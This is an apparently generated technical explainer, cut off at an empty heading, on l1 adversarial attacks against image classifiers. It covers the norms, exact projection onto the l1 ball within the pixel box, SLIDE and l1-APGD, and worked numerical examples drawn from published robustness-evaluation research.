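# Sparse l1 adversarial attacks on image classifiers: FAB, Square Attack and the repair of l1 gradient attacks

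## Small perturbations, the l1 norm and the limits of pixel values

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier put it in the wrong class. The name "adversarial examples" for such altered images comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that changes too small to see could switch a neural network's answer. When someone claims that a classifier is robust to small changes, other researchers use attacks to test the claim. Two such attacks are FAB (the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack), which uses the classifier's gradients, and Square Attack, which needs only its output scores. Both have versions for l1 perturbations, where the total size of the changes to all the colour values must stay under a limit.

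A classifier f takes an image x as a list of d numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so d is 3,072. Each number is a coordinate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit and written f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and chooses the class with the highest logit. The image lies on the decision boundary when the logit of the correct class y ties with the highest of the others. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of d small changes that moves x across that boundary.

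Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack has been tried on each one. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. For a given classifier, a lower figure means a stronger attack.

### Four measures of a small change

A toy image has four coordinates, (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4). One perturbation raises the first coordinate by 0.8 and leaves the rest unchanged. Another raises all four by 0.2. How their sizes compare depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single number.

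| Norm | What it measures | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of coordinates changed | 1 | 4 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| l∞ | largest single change | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both perturbations have an l1 norm of 0.8, but l1 attacks tend to return ones like the first, which puts all the change in one coordinate. Suppose that near this image, the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's at rates of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for each unit added to the four coordinates. An attacker can get such rates from the gradient. Adding 0.8 to the first coordinate gains 3.2, while adding 0.2 to each coordinate gains 0.2 × (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 1.6. A unit of change adds the same amount to the l1 norm in any coordinate, so it is best spent on the coordinate with the steepest rate. The l∞ norm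 limits each coordinate separately, so an attacker does best by using the full allowance in every coordinate that helps.

Sparse changes are a reasonable test of a classifier because they leave most of the image intact and so, as Croce and Hein (2021) argue in *Mind the Box*, should not alter the decision. One could limit the number of changed coordinates directly with the l0 norm, but minimising that number is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The l1 norm is a common substitute because it still encourages sparsity and is convex, which makes it much easier to optimise.

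An l1 budget does not enforce sparsity, though. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 budget and added a cap on how far any one coordinate could move. They ran three existing attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers, 18 combinations in all. With caps of 32/255 or less, about an eighth of the full range, the attacks kept a median 97% of the success they had without a cap. The largest change to any coordinate typically fell by about 80%. Effective support is the squared l1 norm divided by the squared l2 norm, which gives 1 and 4 for the two toy perturbations. It nearly tripled with the caps.

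The CIFAR-10 part of that result used an l1 budget of 4, a third of the usual one, so it may not carry over to larger budgets. The result also varied more on classifiers trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. On one such model, trained against l1 attacks, a cap of 32/255 barely reduced the attack's success, although the attack had changed the prediction for fewer than 9% of the images without a cap. On two models trained against l∞ attacks, the same attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tried. The classifier, as well as the norm, therefore seems to affect how much an l1 attack relies on large changes.

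### A radius of 12 inside a box

Croce and Hein use the usual limit on CIFAR-10, an l1 radius ε of 12. A perturbation of that size can move 12 of an image's 3,072 coordinates all the way from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three coordinates. Spread evenly over the whole image, it would shift every coordinate by about 1/256, or one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

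The l1 limit is hard to rank against the l2 and l∞ limits. Twelve full-range changes have an l2 norm of about 3.5, compared with a customary l2 radius of 0.5, and each change far exceeds the customary l∞ radius of 8/255. But a perturbation that moves every coordinate by 8/255 has an l1 norm of about 96. A classifier can hold up well against one kind of change and poorly against the other.

Since a coordinate cannot go below 0 or above 1, every valid image lies in a box with d dimensions. Together with the radius, the box defines the allowed set S:

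S = { z : |z_1 − x_1| + … + |z_d − x_d| ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ z_i ≤ 1 for every i }

The box has little effect on l∞ attacks, because a shift of 8/255 goes outside it only where a coordinate is already close to 0 or 1. It changes the set of allowed perturbations much more for l1 attacks. The l1 ball, meaning all points within l1 distance 12 of the original, extends 12 units along each axis, but the box lets each coordinate change by at most one unit. The ball's corners, where a single coordinate uses the whole budget, therefore all lie outside the box. In the toy example, the first coordinate starts at 0.2 and can rise by only 0.8, so an attacker with a budget of 1.2 has to use the remaining 0.4 on the second coordinate.

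In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested an l1 version of DeepFool that ignored the limits on pixel values. DeepFool repeatedly replaces the decision boundary with a flat approximation and moves the image to it. On a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the l1 version fooled the classifier almost 100% of the time while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. Clipping them back into range afterwards cut the success rate to 13%, and clipping at every iteration did not help. The researchers' own attack, SparseFool, also uses a flat approximation of the boundary but changes one coordinate at a time, moving on to the next when a coordinate reaches its limit.

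Shirian and colleagues found a similar effect with per-coordinate caps. With a cap of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when they enforced the cap throughout its search, and on 47% when they clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap. Clipping after the search removes part of the perturbation, and the attack can no longer reallocate that part to other coordinates.

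### Two problems, and why failure proves little

An attacker can ask whether any image in S fools the classifier, or how small a fooling change can be. The fixed-budget problem is to

find z in S such that max_{k≠y} f_k(z) > f_y(z).

Because the decision itself flips abruptly and offers no slope to climb, fixed-budget attacks maximise a smoother quantity, a loss L(f(z), y) that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct class. The minimum-norm problem drops the radius and asks for the smallest change that works:

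minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to max_{k≠y} f_k(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ) and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

Solving the second problem answers the first for every radius at once, as Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, and it is correspondingly harder. FAB is a minimum-norm attack. So is SparseFool, and so are three others that serve as yardsticks for l1 attacks:

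- EAD, from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, minimises a weighted sum of a classification loss, the l1 distance and the squared l2 distance, all inside the box.
- B&B, from Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, starts at a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards the original.
- ALMA, the attack of Rony and colleagues, adds to the distance a penalty for images that are still correctly classified, and adjusts the weight of that penalty at every step.

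These attacks are heuristics, so none is guaranteed to find the true minimum. Finding it is NP-hard for any non-trivial network, and the exact methods that exist do not scale to large ones. Croce and Hein (2020) say in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum.

The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, so an attack can show that a classifier is not robust on an image but cannot show that it is. If an attack finds a harmful perturbation of l1 size 9, the classifier is certainly not robust on that image at radius 12. If the smallest one it finds has size 15, the true minimum could still be 14 or 3, so robustness at radius 12 remains undecided. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true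 robust accuracy. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence has to hold against every possible attack, including those nobody has tried.

The bound can be loose. On the same adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, Brendel and colleagues got a median l1 distance of 0.0193 from EAD and 0.0038 from B&B, on the scale they use. Judged by EAD alone, the classifier would have seemed about five times as robust as it did under B&B. This is why evaluators run several attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest change that any of them found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that one cannot tell which from a fixed set of tests.

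### Move, then project

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as both a test and a source of training examples. It repeats two operations. From the current image x⁽ᵗ⁾ it moves in a direction that raises the loss, and then it projects, which means going to the nearest point of the allowed set in ordinary straight-line distance:

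u = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · s(g)

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = the point of S nearest to u

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x⁽ᵗ⁾, η is the step size, and s maps the gradient to the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of fixed length, with length measured in the attack's norm. For an l∞ or l2 attack, S uses that norm in place of l1.

For l∞, the direction of steepest ascent is the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. With a gradient of (4, 2, 1, 1) and a step size of 0.1, the step is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). For l2, the direction is the gradient divided by its l2 norm, which keeps the proportions and gives a step of roughly (0.085, 0.043, 0.021, 0.021). For l1, ignoring the box of allowed pixel values, the entire step goes into the first coordinate, where the gradient is largest. Moving one coordinate at a time is slow when there are 3,072, so SLIDE,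 an l1 version of PGD from 2019, moves a fixed share of the coordinates in each step. The projection is also more complicated for l1, because the nearest point has to satisfy both the budget and the box.

PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss that is too low to flip the decision. A restart runs the attack again from a random point near the original, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Those experiments used l∞ perturbations, and the conjecture also depends on the gradients being informative.

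### When gradients mislead

A white-box attack has full access to the classifier, including its gradients. A black-box attack can only submit images and receive the output, which may be the scores for all classes or just the winning class. Comparisons between attacks have to account for the computation each one uses, which is usually measured in queries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each forward pass through the network (computing the scores) and each backward pass (computing the gradient) as one query, so a basic PGD step uses two. Black-box attacks use only forward passes.

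In principle, white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and do whatever a black-box attacker does. In practice, some classifiers have gradients that are useless for finding harmful changes even though such changes exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking. Very large logits are enough to cause it, even if nobody intended to deceive an attacker. The loss in ordinary PGD is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. If two classes have logits 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the decision unchanged but lowers the second probability to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

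Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, was enough to give a much lower and more accurate robustness estimate.

Gradient masking can also come from processing steps that have no usable derivative, randomness at classification time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Attacks designed to get around it broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Carlini and colleagues stress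 that masking can stop an attack without removing any harmful perturbations.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of gradient masking. An attack's success rate should rise with the radius and reach 100% when the radius is unlimited. If either fails, something other than robustness is stopping the attack. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. The symptom most relevant to Square Attack is a black-box attack that outperforms white-box ones. This should be impossible if the gradient attack works, but it is common on classifiers that mask their gradients.

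## How projecting and then clipping weakened earlier l1 attacks

Gradient masking is a property of the classifier, but an attack can also miss harmful changes because of a fault in its own design, even when the gradients are informative. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein identified two such faults in the l1 versions of PGD that existed in 2021. The first is in how many coordinates each gradient step changes. The second, which this section covers, is in how the attacks bring an image back into the allowed set S after the step.

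Both attacks they examined came out of work on training classifiers to resist several kinds of perturbation at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced SLIDE in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used a closely related attack that changes a random number of coordinates, between 5 and 20, at each step. Each attack returns to S by projecting onto the l1 ball, ignoring the box, and then clipping every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping was the normal way to keep images inside the box. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) reports that the main attacks of its time all did it.

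Both groups partly account for the box when choosing a step. SLIDE skips a coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 if the gradient points further out. Maini and colleagues do the same, because their attack could otherwise get stuck repeatedly pushing one coordinate against its limit. But a coordinate close to its limit can still overshoot, and the projection onto the ball then counts the overshoot against the budget.

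### Budget spent outside the box

Suppose an image has two coordinates, a bright one at 0.9 and a dark one at 0.2, so x = (0.9, 0.2). The budget ε is 0.6. A gradient step has moved the image to u = (1.9, 0.9), which raises the bright coordinate by 1.0 and the dark one by 0.7. The total change is 1.7, almost three times the budget.

To project onto the l1 ball, the attack subtracts the same amount from every change and sets any change that would become negative to zero. It picks the amount that makes the remaining changes add up to ε. Here the amount is 0.55, which leaves changes of 0.45 and 0.15 and gives the point (1.35, 0.35). Since 1.35 is not a valid colour value, the clip lowers it to 1.0, which removes 0.35 of the budget. The result is (1.0, 0.35), with a total change of only 0.25.

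The bright coordinate can rise by at most 0.1. An attack that accounts for this limit has 0.5 left for the dark coordinate, so it uses the whole budget and ends at (1.0, 0.7). That point is also nearer to u, and a projection is supposed to find the nearest point. Reversing the two stages does not fix the problem. Clipping first and then projecting uses the full budget in this example, but it cancels the useful change to the bright coordinate.

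| Method | Result | Budget used | Straight-line distance to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (1.0, 0.35) | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Clip, then project onto the ball | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Exact projection onto S | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.92 |

### The exact projection

The exact projection is the solution z of this problem:

minimise ‖z − u‖₂² subject to ‖z − x‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ z_i ≤ 1 for every i.

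(The paper prints "arg max" here, where it needs "arg min".) No coordinate should move away from u_i, since that would use up budget and increase the distance. It only remains to decide how far each coordinate moves towards u_i. For each one, let

- a_i = |u_i − x_i|, the change that the gradient step proposes;
- γ_i = the room in that direction, which is 1 − x_i if the step raises the coordinate and x_i if it lowers it;
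- w_i = the change that the projection keeps.

The problem then becomes

minimise ½ Σ (a_i − w_i)² subject to Σ w_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ γ_i for every i.

If the proposed changes fit within the budget after each is capped at its available room γ_i, then w_i = min(a_i, γ_i), and the projection only clips u to the box.

Otherwise there is not enough budget to go round. Adding a little to w_i reduces the objective at the rate a_i − w_i, which is the part of the proposed change still missing. Suppose one coordinate is missing 0.5 and another is missing 0.2. Shifting a little budget to the coordinate that is missing 0.5 brings z nearer to u, provided that this coordinate still has room and the other has some change to give up. At the optimum no such shift can help, so every coordinate strictly between zero and its limit must be missing the same amount, λ. A coordinate whose proposed change is smaller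 than λ keeps nothing. A coordinate that has filled its room may be missing more than λ, but it cannot use any more budget. One formula covers all of these cases:

w_i = max(0, min(a_i − λ, γ_i)), with λ chosen so that Σ w_i = ε.

Moving each x_i by w_i in the direction of u_i gives the projected image. Croce and Hein derive the same result from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard tests for an optimum under constraints. Because the problem is convex, a point that meets them is the global minimum. In the two-coordinate example, the room is 0.1 for the bright coordinate and 0.8 for the dark one, and λ = 0.2. The bright coordinate moves by min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.1 and the dark one by min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5.

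*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already given the formula in the same form, with λ as the root of an equation. Croce and Hein learned of this only after a conference had accepted their own paper. They credit the earlier work with the form of the solution, but not with an algorithm or an analysis of its computational complexity. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) had studied projection onto an l1 ball cut by a box, and noted that a box generally complicates the problem unless each coordinate's interval contains zero. In an attack, every interval contains zero because any coordinate may be left unchanged. Croce and Hein had also already built the box into FAB, but FAB solves a different problem because it projects onto a flat approximation of the decision boundary.

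### Finding λ by sorting

As λ rises from zero, the total of the kept changes falls in straight segments. Each coordinate stays at its limit until λ reaches a_i − γ_i. From there its kept change shrinks exactly as fast as λ grows, until it reaches zero at λ = a_i. The slope of the total can therefore change only at these two breakpoints per coordinate, and between breakpoints it depends only on M, the number of coordinates that are shrinking. This gives a simple procedure:

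1. Compute the total at λ = 0. If it is at most ε, clip u to the box and stop.
2. Sort the breakpoints in increasing order and drop any that are not above zero.
3. Go from one breakpoint to the next, reducing the total by M times the gap between them. Add one to M at each a_i − γ_i, and subtract one at each a_i.
4. If the next breakpoint would take the total below ε, stop before it. The answer is the current λ plus (current total − ε) / M.

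Suppose the budget is 1.2 and a gradient step moves the four-coordinate image from the previous section, (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), to (1.7, 1.1, 0.2, 0.6). With each change cut to its room, the total change is 2.0. The changes to the coordinates that start at 0.7 and 0.4 begin to shrink as soon as λ rises above 0, so M = 2. At λ = 0.1 the total is 1.8, and the change to the coordinate that starts at 0.5 begins to shrink too, so M = 3. At λ = 0.2 the total is 1.5, and the change to the coordinate that starts at 0.4 has reached zero, so M = 2 again. At the next breakpoint, 0.5, the total would be 0.9, which is below the budget, so λ = 0.2 + (1.5 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.35.

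| Original value | Proposed change | Room | Size of change kept, exact projection | Size of change kept, project then clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.20 | 0.97 |

Sorting takes time of order d log d, where d is the number of coordinates, and the walk through the breakpoints takes time of order d. A CIFAR-10 image has at most 6,144 breakpoints. Standard methods for projecting onto the l1 ball alone also sort the coordinates and also take time of order d log d, so the exact projection costs essentially no more than the flawed one. (The paper's printed listing sorts in decreasing order, which cannot work when λ starts from zero. The proof has the right order.)

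Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection instead of sorting, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The same formula covers their cap on how far any single coordinate may move, because a cap of c replaces γ_i with the smaller of γ_i and c.

### Why clipped steps land short

Write P(u) for the exact projection and A(u) for the result of projecting onto the ball and then clipping. Croce and Hein prove, as Lemma 2.1, that for every u

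‖P(u) − x‖₁ ≥ ‖A(u) − x‖₁.

The clipped point is never farther from the original image than the exact projection. A(u) follows the same formula, max(0, min(a_i − λ, γ_i)), but its threshold λ is computed for the ball alone. That computation also counts the part of each change beyond its limit γ_i toward the budget, so the threshold is at least as high as the exact one. In the two-coordinate example it is 0.55 instead of 0.2. A higher threshold cannot increase any coordinate's change, and it reduces every change that is strictly between zero and its limit.

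The inequality is strict under mild conditions. The step must exceed the budget, and its projection onto the ball must land outside the box, so that clipping changes it. In addition, either the exact projection must use the whole budget, or the step must have moved at least one coordinate to a new value that is still between 0 and 1. A(u) falls short of the budget by exactly the amount that clipping removes, because clipping moves a coordinate straight back towards its original value.

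Croce and Hein describe this as hiding part of S from the attack, though every point can still be reached, since a step that ends inside S stays where it is. But points that use the whole budget and have some coordinate at exactly 0 or 1 become hard to reach. After a step that goes over the budget, project-then-clip can return such a point only if the projection onto the ball puts that coordinate exactly on its limit. If the projection leaves the coordinate past its limit, clipping shrinks the perturbation, which then no longer uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein expect the highest losses on the low-dimensional faces of S, roughly its edges and corners, where many points both use the whole budget and have coordinates at their limits.

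### How much the exact projection helped

To see how large the shortfall could be, Croce and Hein ran a simulation without a classifier. They drew random images and a random point in the allowed set around each, took a step that changed k coordinates, and projected the result both ways, with 100 samples for each k. When k was below 50, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the l1 ball, while project-then-clip landed far inside it. SLIDE is in this range, since it changes 31 coordinates per step on CIFAR-10.

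The simulation probably overstates the damage to SLIDE, though. Each simulated step had an l1 length equal to the radius. In Croce and Hein's tests at radius 12, SLIDE took steps of length 3.06, or about 0.1 for each of its 31 coordinates. Maini and colleagues used steps of length 1. An image that starts inside the box cannot leave it by more than the length of the step, so one clip can shorten SLIDE's perturbation by at most 3.06, out of a budget of 12, and that of Maini and colleagues' attack by at most 1. Both attacks also skip coordinates that are already at their limits, which the simulated steps did not. The next step starts from the clipped image, so it can use some of the remaining budget on other coordinates.

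Tests on real classifiers fit this picture. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, the attack of Maini and colleagues, and two forms of their own l1-APGD for 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, once with each projection. They used two classifiers, one they had trained against l1 attacks and one other researchers had trained against l2 attacks. The exact projection led to higher losses and lower robust accuracy in almost every case. l1-APGD improved considerably, most clearly on the l2-trained classifier, while the two older attacks improved only slightly. Step length may explain much of this difference, since l1-APGD starts with steps as long as the radius, but Croce and Hein did not test that separately.

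The exact projection alone accounts for little of l1-APGD's lead over SLIDE. With 100 iterations each, the original SLIDE left a robust accuracy of 66.6% on the l1-trained classifier, against 61.3% for l1-APGD. On the l2-trained classifier, the figures were 32.3% and 27.1%. Giving SLIDE the exact projection closed only a small part of these gaps. Yet l1-APGD was clearly weaker without the exact projection, so the improvements depend on one another and their effects can't simply be added up. Croce and Hein plot the runs with changed projections but don't tabulate them, and two classifiers are a small sample, so these results don't give a precise figure for the projection's share.

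Clipping does far more harm when an attack cannot correct for it afterwards. In the capped tests of Shirian and colleagues, the worst case was FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its radius as it runs. Clipping only its finished perturbations gave a success rate of 4%, compared with about 92% when the cap applied throughout the attack. Their cap is also much tighter than the box, so clipping removed more of the perturbation.

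### Why the box matters less under l2 and l∞

Under l∞, each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so clipping one at a pixel limit wastes no budget that another could have used. The allowed set is a box in which coordinate i runs from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). Clipping to the l∞ ball and then to the pixel limits therefore gives the exact projection onto this set.

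Like an l1 budget, an l2 budget is shared between coordinates, so projecting and then clipping can leave some of it unused. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that clipping to the box first and then projecting onto the l2 ball gives a point that satisfies both constraints. It may not be the nearest such point.

In practice, clipping usually removes much less of an l2 attack's perturbation, because the change to each coordinate is smaller. The usual l2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each coordinate by about 0.009. If colour values were distributed evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than 1% of coordinates would leave that range. An l1 budget of 12 spread evenly over 31 coordinates moves each by about 0.39, and under the same assumption 39% of them would leave the range. Real l2 perturbations are less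 even, but none within that radius can move any coordinate by more than 0.5.

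## How many colour values to change in each gradient step

The other fault that Croce and Hein found in the earlier l1 attacks is in the gradient step, before the projection. Each step changes k coordinates. This update size, which papers often call the sparsity of the update, can be a count or a share of all coordinates. SLIDE keeps k fixed for the whole attack, although the best value depends on the image and the classifier. In response, Croce and Hein built l1-APGD, which adjusts k as it runs.

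### Too slow one coordinate at a time

When pixel values have no limits, the steepest l1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, which Maini and colleagues call inefficient. With limits, most of such a step's length is wasted, because a coordinate can change by at most one unit. Ten such steps can therefore use at most 10 units of a budget of 12, even if each changes a new coordinate across its whole range. A more typical coordinate has room for about half a unit, so the attack would need about 24 steps to use its whole budget.

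Tramèr and Boneh compared changing one coordinate per step with changing many, using ordinarily trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Over runs of up to 1,000 steps, changing a well-chosen share of the coordinates at once led to a far higher loss than changing one. It also beat an l1 attack that uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves part of the way towards the allowed point that lies furthest in the gradient's direction. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the Frank–Wolfe attack does worse because its steps shrink. Its t-th step is proportional to 1/t, so the first few steps largely determine the outcome, which suits a convex problem but not a classifier's loss, which has local peaks.

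### SLIDE's fixed share

Tramèr and Boneh wanted an l1 attack for adversarial training, which has to attack the training images over and over. Training on a weak attack gives no robustness, and strong optimisation attacks such as EAD would have taken too long. Their attack, SLIDE (Sparse l1 Descent), starts with a perturbation r of zero and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + r.
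2. Find the q-th percentile of the gradient's absolute values. Set e_i to the sign of g_i for every coordinate at or above that percentile, and to 0 for the rest. Also set e_i to 0 if the coordinate is already at 0 or 1 and the gradient points further out.
3. Add η · e / ‖e‖₁ to r, where η is the step length.
4. Project r back, first onto the l1 ball and then into the box.

With q at 99%, SLIDE changes the 1% of coordinates with the largest absolute gradients, or 31 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Dividing by ‖e‖₁ keeps the total length of the step at η, so each of the 31 moves by η/31, regardless of the size of its gradient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this kind of update "K-hot coordinate descent" in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*.

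The percentile q's other advantage, according to Tramèr and Boneh, is that it directly controls how concentrated each step is. Their argument does not favour any particular value of q, and they compared several by experiment. When they used SLIDE for training, they had to draw q at random between 80% and 99.5%, because a classifier trained with one fixed value overfitted.

SLIDE did well by the standards of 2019. Tramèr and Boneh compared it with EAD, which needs more computation, on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of about 7.8. They ran SLIDE with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. The two attacks gave robust accuracies within half a point of each other on three classifiers, and EAD's was 1.8 points lower on the fourth.

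### The steepest step inside the box

Speed was the original reason for changing several coordinates at once. Croce and Hein show that the box gives another: once pixel limits are part of the problem, the steepest step itself usually changes many coordinates. For a step from the original image x that may spend the whole budget ε, the problem is

maximise ⟨g, δ⟩ subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

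Here ⟨g, δ⟩ is the sum of all the products g_i δ_i, which is the rise in the loss that the gradient predicts. No coordinate should move against the sign of its gradient, because that would use budget and lower the predicted loss. So the only open question is how much of the budget each coordinate gets. Let b_i be that amount, and let γ_i again be the room available, now in the direction of the gradient's sign. The problem becomes

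maximise Σ |g_i| b_i subject to Σ b_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ b_i ≤ γ_i for every i.

Suppose a coordinate with a gradient of 3 still has room, while one with a gradient of 2 has received 0.1 of the budget. Moving that 0.1 to the first coordinate raises the predicted loss by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1. Any such swap improves the step, so the best step changes a coordinate only if every coordinate with a larger gradient is full.

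This gives a simple rule. Sort the coordinates by the absolute size of their gradients, largest first, and go down the list. Let k be the smallest number of coordinates whose rooms add up to at least ε. Then

- the first k − 1 coordinates each move all the way to their limit;
- the k-th coordinate gets whatever budget is left;
- the remaining coordinates do not move.

If the rooms of all the coordinates add up to less than ε, every coordinate goes to its limit. The rule is Proposition 2.2 in the paper. (The printed statement sorts the gradients in the wrong direction, but the proof has it right.)

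Take the image (0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2), with gradient (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and a budget of 1.2:

| Original value | Gradient | Room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.7 | −2 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first coordinate rises by 0.6 to 1, which uses half the budget. The second could fall by 0.7, but only 0.6 of the budget is left. The step is (0.6, −0.6, 0, 0), with k = 2, and the predicted rise in the loss is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.0.

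An attack that splits the same 1.2 equally among the top k coordinates, as SLIDE does, gets these results on the same image:

| k | Change after clipping to the box | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 1.80 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.6, 0, 0) | 3.00 |
| 3 | (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2.40 |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.95 |

With k = 1, half of the step falls outside the box. With k = 3 or 4, the attack uses budget on coordinates with small gradients while the first two still have room. The equal split matches the steepest step at k = 2 only because 0.6 is exactly the first coordinate's room. In general, the steepest step moves coordinates by unequal amounts, which depend on the available room. As in SLIDE, the gradient determines only the order in which coordinates change and the direction of each change.

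### About 25 coordinates for a random image

The steepest step at radius 12 always changes at least 12 coordinates, since none can change by more than one unit. The exact number depends on the image. If every coordinate were 0.5, each could change by only half a unit, so the step would change 24. If every coordinate were zero or one, each could change by either a full unit or nothing, depending on its gradient, and the step would change 12, provided that enough of the gradients point inwards. The step would change many more if the steepest coordinates were all close to the limits it pushes them towards.

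Croce and Hein calculate the average for a random image, in which every coordinate is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. They also assume that no gradient is exactly zero and that the gradient does not depend on the image. If x_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − x_i, which means that the room has the same distribution whichever way the gradient points. The order of the coordinates then makes no difference. The expected count is simply the average number of random values between 0 and 1 that one has to add up before the total reaches ε:

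E[k] = Σ P(U₁ + … + U_m < ε), summed over m from 0 to d − 1.

Each U is one of the random values, and the term for m = 0 is 1. At ε = 12 and the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the sum is about 24.67. The values average 1/2, and the last one added takes the total past 12 by about 1/3 on average, so the expected count is about (12 + 1/3) / (1/2). Croce and Hein also prove a lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1) / 2, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down. At this radius the bound is 18.5, which is enough to rule out the one-coordinate step.

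A count of 24.67 is about 0.8% of the coordinates, close to the 1% that SLIDE changes in each step. The attack of Maini and colleagues changes fewer, between 5 and 20 coordinates. Croce and Hein describe their result as at least a partial justification for both attacks.

The calculation gives only a partial answer because real attacks break all its main assumptions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, many photographs have large areas close to black or white, and a classifier's gradient depends on the image. The calculation also covers only a single step that starts at the original image and uses the whole budget. Later steps in a real attack start from a changed image, with some of the budget already used, and a gradient measured at one point may poorly predict the loss 12 units away.

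The random-image calculation also gives little reason to adjust k. The sum of 24 such random values has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the count varies by only about 3 from one random image to the next, and a fixed k of 25 would suit nearly all of them. Evidence for an adaptive k has to come from real images and classifiers.

### How much SLIDE depends on k

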